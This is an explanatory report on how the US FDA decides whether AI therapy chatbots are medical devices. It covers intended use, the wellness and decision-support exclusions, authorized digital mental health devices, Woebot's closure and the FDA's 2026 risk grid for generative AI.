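# FDA Regulation of AI Therapy Chatbots: Transparency, Patient Safety and Privacy Gaps

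## What does the FDA regulate, and what is a therapy chatbot?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that oversees medicines, medical devices and most food. Its device center reviews pacemakers, X-ray machines and some software, because software can also diagnose or treat illness. A therapy chatbot is any conversational AI that people use for mental health support or treatment, whatever its maker claims. Only some therapy chatbots fall under the FDA's device rules, because the agency's authority depends largely on what a company intends its product to do.

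The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing for a panel of outside experts, reports that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and that many of them do not get consistent treatment. It also cites estimates that tens of thousands of apps offer to monitor or support mental health. Most of the commercial apps are consumer wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed.

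### How a language model produces a reply

Newer therapy chatbots generally run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually at random but weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

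Suppose a user writes that work has become unbearable. The model might give "I'm" a 30 percent chance of opening the reply and "What" a 10 percent chance. "I'm" will probably lead to an expression of sympathy, and "What" to a question. The choice of each later word depends on the earlier ones, so two replies to the same message can be very different.

Developers can reduce the randomness until the software nearly always picks the most likely token. Replies still vary with the wording of the message, what the user wrote earlier, the hidden instructions that the company places at the start of each conversation, and the version of the model. Many companies build their chatbots on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm runs, and that firm's updates can change the chatbot's replies. A fluent reply can also be false, an error that engineers call a hallucination.

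Language models are a type of generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA defined generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content such as text, audio or video, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Older, scripted chatbots select from messages that their makers wrote, so a reviewer can read every message before the product goes on sale. Nobody can list a generative chatbot's replies in advance, which, as MedTech Dive reported, makes the technology harder to evaluate for safety and to check for a gradual decline in performance.

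### Four kinds of product

Products that look alike on a phone can have very different standing with the FDA. Prescription therapy devices are programs that the agency has reviewed and that a clinician prescribes for a particular disorder. Many teach exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment in which patients learn to test unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that keep their symptoms going. A recent example is Motivista, a smartphone program from Click Therapeutics for adults with schizophrenia. It treats negative symptoms, such as lost motivation and flattened emotion, and patients use it alongside clinician-managed outpatient care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*).

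A wellness app, by contrast, offers help with stress, sleep or mood without claiming to treat a disorder, so many such apps fall outside the device rules. Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash runs on a model the company developed for psychology. The psychologist Thomas Hull presented Ash to the FDA's advisers in November 2025 as support for stress and relationship problems. He argued that generative wellness products can remain low risk under existing guidance, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

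Companion bots simulate a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and their makers market them as companionship or entertainment. At the same meeting, Sneha Dave, who directs the patient group Generation Patient, said that these bots often serve teenagers and young adults as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. She asked the FDA to regulate them as medical devices.

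General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, including mental health. In a *JMIR Mental Health* study cited in testimony at the November 2025 meeting, according to MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models reported using one for mental health. The share of all adults would be lower, since not all adults use these models. The figure is also at least a year old, and someone who asked a single question about sleep may count the same as someone who talked with a chatbot every night for months.

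According to the FDA, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the advisers about a gray area of products that companies market for one purpose but people use as mental health tools. The panel's discussion left out most of these products. Its chairperson, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting concerned generative AI devices intended for mental health conditions, not the generative tools available to everyone.

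### What makes software a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use" in diagnosing a disease or other condition, or in curing, easing, treating or preventing disease. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, unless they work mainly through chemical action, as drugs do. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several software functions from the definition, including hospital administration and electronic patient records.

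Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. Intended use means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling, and the FDA looks for it in their statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The same program is therefore a device if one company offers it as a treatment for depression, but may not be one if another company offers it as a conversation partner.

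The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices have the lowest risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices have moderate risk, and Class III devices have high risk. The FDA has most often placed AI-enabled devices in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

General controls apply to devices in all three classes, with some exemptions. They require a company to register with the FDA, list its products, keep a quality system for design and manufacture, and report adverse events. Special controls are additional requirements that the agency writes for a specific type of device. Pamela Scott of the FDA told the advisers that the special controls for existing therapy software without AI include software validation, hazard analysis, labeling and well-controlled clinical trials. Gupta (2025),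 the head of the agency's neurodiagnostic team, said in the presentation *FDA Perspective* that a new type of diagnostic software might also need a plan for managing its performance after release.

A company that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device has three main routes.

| Route | Devices it serves | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one, known as the predicate |
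| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | Regulatory controls can give reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, without reliance on a predicate |

A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, and later products can cite the first one as their predicate in a 510(k). In June 2021 Cognoa obtained a De Novo classification for software that helps clinicians diagnose autism in young children. Four years later the FDA (2025) cleared the same product, by then called Canvas Dx, through 510(k), with the 2021 version as predicate. The only change was a plan for future updates to its algorithm, and Cognoa submitted no new clinical testing.

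The first generative chatbot to treat a psychiatric disorder would probably need at least a De Novo classification, because the FDA has authorized nothing similar that could serve as its predicate. The special controls written for it would apply to later products of the same type. Some critics oppose 510(k) review for any such product. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, told the November meeting that 510(k) review was inappropriate for them and that the FDA should require randomized controlled trials under either of the other routes.

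The FDA also decides whether a device needs a prescription. A device needs one if people can use it safely only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner, and most digital mental health devices authorized so far require one. To sell a device over the counter, a company must show that consumers can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber. The FDA may ask for tests of how ordinary people use the product, or for instructions that guide them through their first use. Moving a cleared device from prescription to over-the-counter sale would probably take a new submission. Prescription requirements matter for chatbots because much of their appeal is that anyone can use one without seeing a clinician first.

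The broad scope of chatbots is a related difficulty. Each digital mental health device authorized by November 2025 targeted a specific condition, such as insomnia. A chatbot can discuss insomnia, grief and panic in one evening, but its maker would have to tell the FDA which of these it is meant to treat.

### What the FDA has authorized

In November 2025 the FDA counted more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, and its staff wrote that none was authorized for mental health uses. Fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI had reached the market, for conditions including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), substance use disorders, insomnia, depression and anxiety. Early ones included reSET, Somryst and EndeavorRx, which is for children with ADHD. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on the website of the app maker veisund, reports that four more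 psychiatric programs have gained clearance since 2024 and that none uses generative AI. One of the four, Motivista, was cleared on July 30, 2026.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995. In mid-2025 it had 1,247 entries, 96 percent of them cleared through 510(k), according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of changes to the device center's website, records an update to the list on September 4, 2026. The list then had 1,614 devices, none of which used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

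A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, likewise told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a generative AI device. The FDA has given several of these devices its "breakthrough" designation, which offers a company closer contact with reviewers and faster review but not permission to sell. Some generative AI products are nevertheless being used to treat patients through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that does not require marketing authorization first.

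Part of the list seems to conflict with the FDA's count of zero. Moen (2026) pointed out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?* that six of the entries are aids for diagnosing autism. Five of the six predate the November 2025 meeting. All six belong to two product lines, Cognoa's Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, which tracks a child's eyes during videos. They are on the list because it covers all kinds of AI, including machine learning that classifies cases without generating anything.

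Canvas Dx shows how different such software is from a chatbot. A caregiver and a clinician each fill in a questionnaire, and a trained analyst scores video of the child. The algorithm uses these inputs to produce a positive, negative or indeterminate result. In the main study, which included 425 children, it gave a positive or negative result for only about 32 percent. Within that group, it correctly classified 98 percent of the children with autism and 79 percent of those without it. The FDA permits its use only as an aid to a clinician's diagnosis.

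Moen found no explanation in the FDA's documents for why the agency wrote that no AI device had authorization for mental health uses. The FDA briefing that contains this statement includes autism in its definition of mental illness and gives autism aids as an example of digital mental health diagnostics. The FDA's list gives neurology as the lead review panel for all six entries, but this does not show that staff considered autism separate from mental health, because the agency also files therapy software for psychiatric disorders under its neurological device regulations.

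The sentence in the briefing is wrong if taken literally. Michelle Tarver, the director of the device center, made a narrower claim when she opened the meeting. According to the FDA's summary, she said that none of the authorized devices "yet involve generative AI for mental-health conditions". That claim is consistent with the list as it stood then and after the September 2026 update.

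## When does a mental health chatbot count as a medical device?

The FDA decides whether a chatbot is a medical device by looking first at its intended use and then at whether Congress has excluded that type of software from the definition. It chooses not to enforce its requirements against some chatbots that meet the definition.

### How the FDA works out intended use

The current regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), lets the FDA consider a company's statements, the product's design and distribution, and what the company knows. The agency may infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. This matters for general assistants, whose makers almost certainly know that people ask them for emotional support. However, the FDA will not treat a company as intending a new use of an authorized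 or exempted device solely because the company knows that health care providers use or prescribe it that way. That protection does not fit a general assistant, which has no authorization and which people use on their own.

A company's awareness of off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the FDA has not authorized, would not necessarily make the assistant a device on its own. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022), an industry-side analysis, argued that the agency must look beyond such awareness. It cited the agency's own comments, which suggest that sales data and other signs of demand would not settle the question.

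Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other evidence of intended use that the FDA may consider, including internal company documents, consumers' intentions and a product's well-known uses and abuses. A company memo that set a target for the number of therapy users could therefore be more damaging to the company than the fact that people use its chatbot for therapy.

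Intended use can also change after a product goes on sale. A seller who intends a different use from the original maker's must supply labeling for that use. A startup that builds a depression treatment on another firm's foundation model would therefore be responsible for the new use, even if the model's developer never made a medical claim.

### The software that Congress excluded

Software with a health purpose can fall outside the definition of a device. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, quotes an exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exclusion covers software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, easing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. An app that helps people keep regular bedtimes qualifies, but one that gives the same advice to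 treat insomnia does not, because insomnia is a disorder. The exclusion's wording does not mention risk.

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. A therapy chatbot might seem to qualify, since it takes in information about a person's symptoms and offers advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains four conditions that the software must meet:

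- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or from instruments such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition, and the fourth explains why the third matters. A psychologist can check a suggestion to try exposure therapy against the guidelines and what they know of the patient, but the patient usually cannot and may act on it the same evening. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In context, the agency is referring to advice about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, so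 a chatbot that suggests a walk after a bad day is not necessarily a device. The FDA also says it will keep applying its wellness and enforcement policies to software for patients.

Software sold to clinicians does not always qualify for the exclusion either. The FDA considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, so a tool that warned a therapist that a patient might attempt suicide that night would probably be a device. Decision support software can also lose the exclusion if it meets the criteria for Class III, or if the health secretary finds, after public comment, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

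Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the January revision, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that the agency had kept many of its existing policies. The most notable new allowance is for software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is appropriate, so it does not cover chatbots that advise patients.

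### The general wellness policy

The FDA's wellness policy covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. The agency does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether their makers have registered them, followed the labeling and manufacturing rules, or reported injuries. The agency adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

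The FDA's general wellness policy covers two kinds of claim. The first promises a general benefit, such as relaxation, stress management, better sleep or higher self-esteem, without naming a disease. The second names a chronic condition, but says only that a healthy habit may help reduce the risk of it or help people live well with it, and medical experts must generally accept that connection. The FDA's examples include an app that records sleep, work and exercise, which may help users live well with anxiety. The policy does not cover a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

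The test for low risk suits physical products better than conversation. A product fails if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of products that fail are sunlamps, implants, skin lasers, an electrical stimulator for memory and a fitness product that draws blood, none of which endangers people through words.

The FDA recommends that makers judging whether a product is low risk consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. It does regulate computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, so a reviewer could argue that a chatbot teaching the same therapy is not low risk. That argument would be weak against an app that never refers to a disorder, because the statutory exclusion does not depend on the low-risk test.

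Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warned that the revised guidance "introduces new questions and a few ambiguities". For example, the FDA writes in its discussion of wearable sensors that a product is not a wellness product if its labeling, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or gives treatment guidance. Read literally, that would rule out the agency's own example about anxiety. The FDA may have meant this rule only for sensors, but if it also applies to chatbots, many risk not qualifying as wellness products, because a chatbot can bring up depression or suggest a treatment without the company planning it.

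### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

Unlike an excluded product, a product under enforcement discretion is still a device, but the FDA has said that it does not currently intend to enforce the device requirements. One example in the FDA's briefing for the November 2025 advisory committee is software that offers a "skill of the day" to patients with diagnosed psychiatric conditions, who can open the app when anxiety rises and practice a behavioral technique. Another is software that gives educational information, reminders or motivation to people recovering from addiction. The agency considers both low risk.

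A coping exercise can thus have four different standings, depending on what its maker offers it for.

| Purpose the maker gives the exercise | Likely standing |
|---|---|
| To help people relax and manage stress | Not a device |
| To help people live well with anxiety, as part of a healthy lifestyle | Wellness product, if the risk is low |
| To help diagnosed patients keep up their coping skills | Device under enforcement discretion |
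| To treat an anxiety disorder | Device subject to the FDA's requirements |

A company can write and check a daily exercise before any patient sees it, but a generative chatbot might offer an exercise one day and discuss medication doses the next. Its maker therefore cannot safely assume that the "skill of the day" example covers it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA did not specify in its August 2026 discussion paper which generative functions are devices or which would receive enforcement discretion.

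### Four chatbots under the test

A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably does not meet the definition of a device, and so needs no exclusion, even when a user types "be my therapist" and it responds in that role. The test concerns the company's purpose rather than the user's, and the company offers the product for almost any task. The FDA would have a stronger case if the company advertised relief from depression or built a separate mode to deliver a course of treatment. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency's discussion paper lists unclear intended-use boundaries among the risks of generative devices.

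A companion bot with a "therapist" persona is harder to classify. If the company created the persona, its name and description are the company's own statements. A bot described as a psychologist who treats panic attacks looks like a device, and a notice that the conversation is fiction might not change that. If a user created the persona, the company can reply that the words are not its own. The FDA would then have to rely on the circumstances of distribution, such as evidence that the company knew about the persona and promoted it to people searching for help.

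In the FDA briefing, staff described "AI therapists" as "a new kind of digital mental health medical device", wording that points toward regulation. Their sources on the technology's challenges included a PC Mag writer's test of the therapist persona in the chatbot Grok. But the briefing was for discussion only and did not set policy, and staff did not say in it that any particular companion bot was a device.

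A stress app that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy is not necessarily a medical device. Helping users question anxious thoughts before a job interview can count as stress management, even though therapists use the same exercise to treat anxiety disorders. But if a user tells the app that they have panic disorder and it responds with a treatment plan, the app is doing something that the wellness policy does not cover, even though the maker's claims have not changed.

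Software updates can also bring a product under the device rules. Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) warn that this may happen when a company adds features that analyze data, predict risk or suggest a diagnosis. The firm also describes companies with nearly identical software for monitoring patients at home that reach opposite conclusions about whether it is a device, so one pays for compliance while the other risks enforcement.

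A chatbot sold to treat major depression is clearly a medical device. At the November 2025 meeting, the advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot of this kind for adults, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). Treating depression is a medical purpose, so the healthy-lifestyle exclusion and the wellness policy do not apply. The decision support exclusion does not apply either, because the chatbot advises patients. Its maker would need the FDA's permission to sell it.

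### Should the maker's claims decide?

Critics object that this test depends too much on what a company claims, although the danger to users depends on what the chatbot does. Earkick, a chatbot in the form of a cartoon panda, is an example. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported that the company at first avoided the word "therapist" but adopted it after users began writing it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025, as states began to restrict AI therapy, its website replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care".

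Changing those words does not make a conversation with the panda any safer. Karin Andrea Stephan, Earkick's chief executive, defended the product by saying "we're not diagnosing". But software intended to treat a condition is also a device, so her statement would not settle the app's status with the FDA. The FDA acknowledged in its briefing that the range of devices and wellness apps has confused people who may not know the difference. Someone in crisis is unlikely to check which kind they have opened. People have brought lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots whose makers did not market them as therapy.

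The criticism applies more strongly to the FDA's practice than to the regulation, which allows the agency to consider a product's design as well as its maker's claims. The FDA did so in July 2025, when it sent a warning letter to Whoop, the maker of a fitness wristband that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the agency replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, regardless of any disclaimers. The FDA has since become more lenient, and in its 2026 wellness guidance it accepts a wristband that reports blood pressure if the maker has validated the readings and does not imply a medical use.

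That reasoning would be hard to apply to a general assistant, because talking about sadness is not inherently a medical act. It would apply more easily to a bot whose maker programmed it to ask about symptoms of depression, score the answers and choose a treatment.

Defenders of the present line can argue from the statute, since the FDA can interpret Congress's words about intended use and healthy lifestyles but cannot replace them with a test based on risk alone. On *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for its discussion paper, the FDA says that the paper does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing powers or would need new ones. The statutory argument is convincing for general assistants but less so for therapist personas, where the FDA could act on the words that companies already use.

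The FDA's capacity also limits how many chatbots it can review. About 20,000 AI-based mental health apps existed in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, according to *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*. The FDA has authorized very few digital mental health devices of any kind. If every program capable of a therapeutic conversation needed review, the agency would have to assess thousands of small apps and every large language model sold to the public. Limited capacity is a good reason to set priorities, for instance by the number of users or by how a product responds to talk of suicide, but it does not justify treating a chatbot as low risk just because its maker calls it self-care.

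The argument that chatbots could improve access to care is harder to dismiss. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that providers are scarce and care is expensive, and that well-designed chatbots could help people before they reach a crisis. She said the products on sale were not like that, and she wanted federal oversight. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth who is testing a therapy chatbot, worried that strict bans would also stop careful developers, and said that "the traditional system right now is really failing folks". Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for state restrictions, thought that responding to the shortage of therapists by offering a bot to people with serious mental health problems was a privileged position.

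They disagree partly about what would happen without the chatbot. A modest benefit from a cheap app may be worth some risk if the user would otherwise get no help, but the low price is no advantage if the app delays a visit to a clinician or handles a crisis badly. The wellness policy allows such apps to be sold without requiring anyone to find out which outcome is more common.

### What the boundary rewards: the case of Woebot

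A company can sell its chatbot immediately if it avoids medical claims, but if it wants to claim a benefit for depression, it has to run trials, submit the results to the FDA and wait for a decision. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, and Woebot's history suggests that the incentive can matter a lot.

Woebot was a scripted chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), and users did not need a prescription. Its maker, Woebot Health, offered some versions without FDA review and developed others as medical devices. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* carries a disclaimer that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers. Woebot Health called its programs for postpartum and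 general mood and anxiety "investigational" medical devices in slides about its clinical studies. The FDA gave the postpartum depression treatment breakthrough designation in 2021.

The company retired its app on June 30, 2025. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reported that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. The company had this problem before it tried to add generative AI, and then found that the agency had given developers no guidance on testing products based on large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new and planned to avoid the FDA.

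Her account gives only one side, and it doesn't explain why Woebot closed after people had used it for eight years without FDA authorization. The device rules did not force it off the market. More likely, they kept the company from selling authorized treatments as it had planned. Competition probably mattered too. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure both to regulatory uncertainty and to a wider preference for generative systems, which made scripted chatbots look dated. Even so, after years of clinical studies, the company decided that its next product should avoid the regulator, which is a poor result for a system meant to encourage evidence.

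Yara AI co-founder Joe Braidwood responded to the boundary differently. His company, which sold a wellness chatbot trained with the help of mental health experts, shut down later in 2025. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes him as writing that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." His decision shows that a company can be cautious without an order from the FDA, but it did not stop other companies from offering similar products to the same users.

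### Proposals to draw the line by function

Many people who advised the FDA in 2025 wanted a clearer boundary between medical devices and wellness products, but they disagreed on where it should be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that experts at the November meeting asked for such a boundary and also wanted the agency to distinguish chatbots that consumers buy directly from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees.

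*Paranoid Android*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's review of all 116 written comments that arrived by the December 2025 deadline, found that some developers supported a risk-based approach that separates wellness tools from products making clinical claims. Under this approach, whether a chatbot counts as a device would still depend on what its maker claims. Clinician groups wanted the FDA to define terms such as "therapy" and "digital mental health medical device". A definition of therapy could change which chatbots count as devices, because the agency could then compare it with what a chatbot does in conversation.

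In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposed ranking generative functions by what they do, from giving information to acting on their own, and by the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. Covington points out that this framework does not determine whether a function is a device. A chatbot that guides a suicidal user through the night could rank near the top of the scale, but the scale would not apply if the maker had sold the chatbot for companionship.

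Using the same scale to decide which products are devices would answer the critics' main complaint, but it would create new problems. A therapist, a friend and a self-help author may all suggest that someone write down their worries, so a rule that covered any program giving that advice would be far too broad. A narrower rule might cover software that assesses a user's symptoms, chooses a psychological treatment and adjusts it over several sessions. Makers of general assistants would then have to prevent such conversations or seek authorization for them. Such a rule would probably need an act of Congress, at least for software within the healthy-lifestyle exclusion.

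The U.S. Code requires a report to Congress every two years on the risks and benefits of software excluded from the definition of a medical device, with input from patients and consumers. The report must cover the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, so it could record harm from wellness chatbots whose makers never have to report injuries to the FDA. On July 14, 2026, the agency asked the public to submit comments for the next report by August 13, according to Bass, Berry & Sims.

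The UK considers function more openly, but it still takes the maker's intended purpose into account. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. The MHRA asks whether a product has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a mental health condition, and whether its software does enough to count as a device. The rules would probably cover a program that processes a patient's answers and tailors treatment to them, but not a digital copy of a self-help leaflet about depression.

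The British test would not solve the American problem. A product must pass both parts, so the function part can exempt a simple product but cannot bring a sophisticated one under the rules if it lacks a medical purpose. Under UK law, the maker's labeling, instructions and promotional material also determine that purpose. A general assistant whose maker makes no claims about mental health would therefore probably escape device regulation in the UK as well as in the US.

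## What has the FDA proposed for AI in medical products, and how binding is it?

The FDA has no binding rules specifically for generative AI. A company that sells a therapy chatbot as a medical device must follow the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency's regulations and the conditions of its marketing authorization. Since late 2024, the agency has issued guidance, a draft and two sets of questions about AI, and has consulted its outside advisers twice. These documents and consultations don't bind companies, but they give a fair idea of what reviewers may ask for.

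The FDA tends to make policy in stages. It asks questions in a discussion paper or request for comment, proposes recommendations in draft guidance, and adopts them in final guidance. A company may still take a different approach if that approach satisfies the law, but most have good reason to follow final guidance because reviewers may question a departure from it.

| Document or meeting | Date | Status in December 2026 |
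|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee meeting on generative AI devices | November 2024 | Advice, which the FDA may reject |
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans | December 2024, reissued August 2025 | Final, but not binding |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software | January 2025 | Apparently still a draft |
| Request for comment on real-world performance | September 2025 | Questions only |
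| Advisory committee meeting on generative AI for mental health | November 2025 | Advice, which the FDA may reject |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | August 2026 | Questions only; comments closed October 19 |

### The final guidance on planned changes

A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a company expects to make to its device and the tests each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans on December 4, 2024, though *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls that version "initial guidance". The FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* dates the current version August 18, 2025.

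The guidance is only advice, but Congress permitted such plans in section 515C of the Act, and a plan has legal consequences once the FDA authorizes it. In a December 2025 clearance letter, the FDA warned that a company must file a new submission if it departs from its plan in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Without that submission, the device becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", the Act's terms for products that a company may not lawfully sell.

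Such a plan would suit changes to a therapy chatbot such as adding Spanish or a new breathing exercise. It would be much less suitable for an update to the underlying foundation model, because the chatbot's maker may not know what the model's developer will change. Hall Render points out that companies may be unable to specify such changes fully in advance.

### The unfinished draft and the 2025 request

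The January 2025 draft covers AI-enabled device software in general. In it, the FDA recommends what a company should put in its submission to the agency, including what it should tell users, and how it should manage the device from design through everyday use. The FDA had received 48 comments when the comment period closed in April 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover every kind of AI or only the more advanced kinds.

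Two major trade associations told the FDA that the draft partly repeated existing guidance, as McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. The American Medical Association wanted the FDA to finalize the draft. Another group complained that the agency encouraged but did not require companies to monitor their devices after sale, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

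The FDA put the final version on its fiscal 2026 "B-list," the lower of its two priority levels, but seems not to have finished it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency again named AI guidance among its priorities, this time for fiscal 2027.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, but the request did not require anyone to monitor them. It also covered generative AI, according to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA received more than 100 replies, and MedTech Dive found them divided. Patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

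### What the FDA put forward in August 2026

By then the FDA had doubted for some time that its rules suited generative AI. *What does the advent of generative AI mean* (DiAngelo, 2024) reported that the agency had raised the problem in documents for its first advisory committee meeting. The second meeting was a year later and dealt with mental health. On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a 30-page discussion paper with 26 numbered questions. According to Covington, many observers had expected draft guidance instead.

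The FDA says on its website that the paper does not propose policy changes or tell companies what evidence to include in future submissions. A chatbot maker therefore cannot violate it or rely on it as a promise of how reviewers will act.

The FDA's questions concern risk, testing before sale, monitoring after sale, foundation models and AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The agency says reviewers have usually tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch). It suggests assessing a device's competence roughly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. How much testing a device needs would depend on its risk, which the FDA would judge with a two-axis grid.

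### The risk grid

Risk rises along both axes of the grid. The first axis is what a software function does, for which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving non-directive information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

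Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples of how the axes work together. A score for a person's future risk of heart disease is non-directive, while urging a patient to go to the emergency room is directive. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy carries little risk and telling someone how to adjust their long-acting insulin carries a lot, although the software only supplies information in both cases. If software acted on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

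Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risk, under which a company assesses how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The more independently a function acts, the less chance a person has to catch an error, so independence is a rough measure of how likely harm is.

The FDA treats informing and directing as a continuum. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For example, a chatbot that tells a user that people with their symptoms usually do better on a higher dose is not giving general information, even if it then reminds them to consult a doctor.

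The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The agency asks a similar question about tools that generalists use in place of specialists.

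A chatbot can also move from giving information to giving instructions within a single conversation. A user might first ask what antidepressants do and, twenty messages later, ask whether to skip tonight's dose. Innolitics reports that the FDA would judge such systems on how realistic conversations develop. A company therefore could not defend its placement on the grid by showing reviewers only the opening replies.

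A chatbot that fails to recognize an emergency may delay treatment, but one that sends everybody to the emergency room wastes resources, causes anxiety and gradually loses users' trust. In mental health, losing that trust could itself be dangerous, because someone who gets a crisis script every time they mention death may stop mentioning it.

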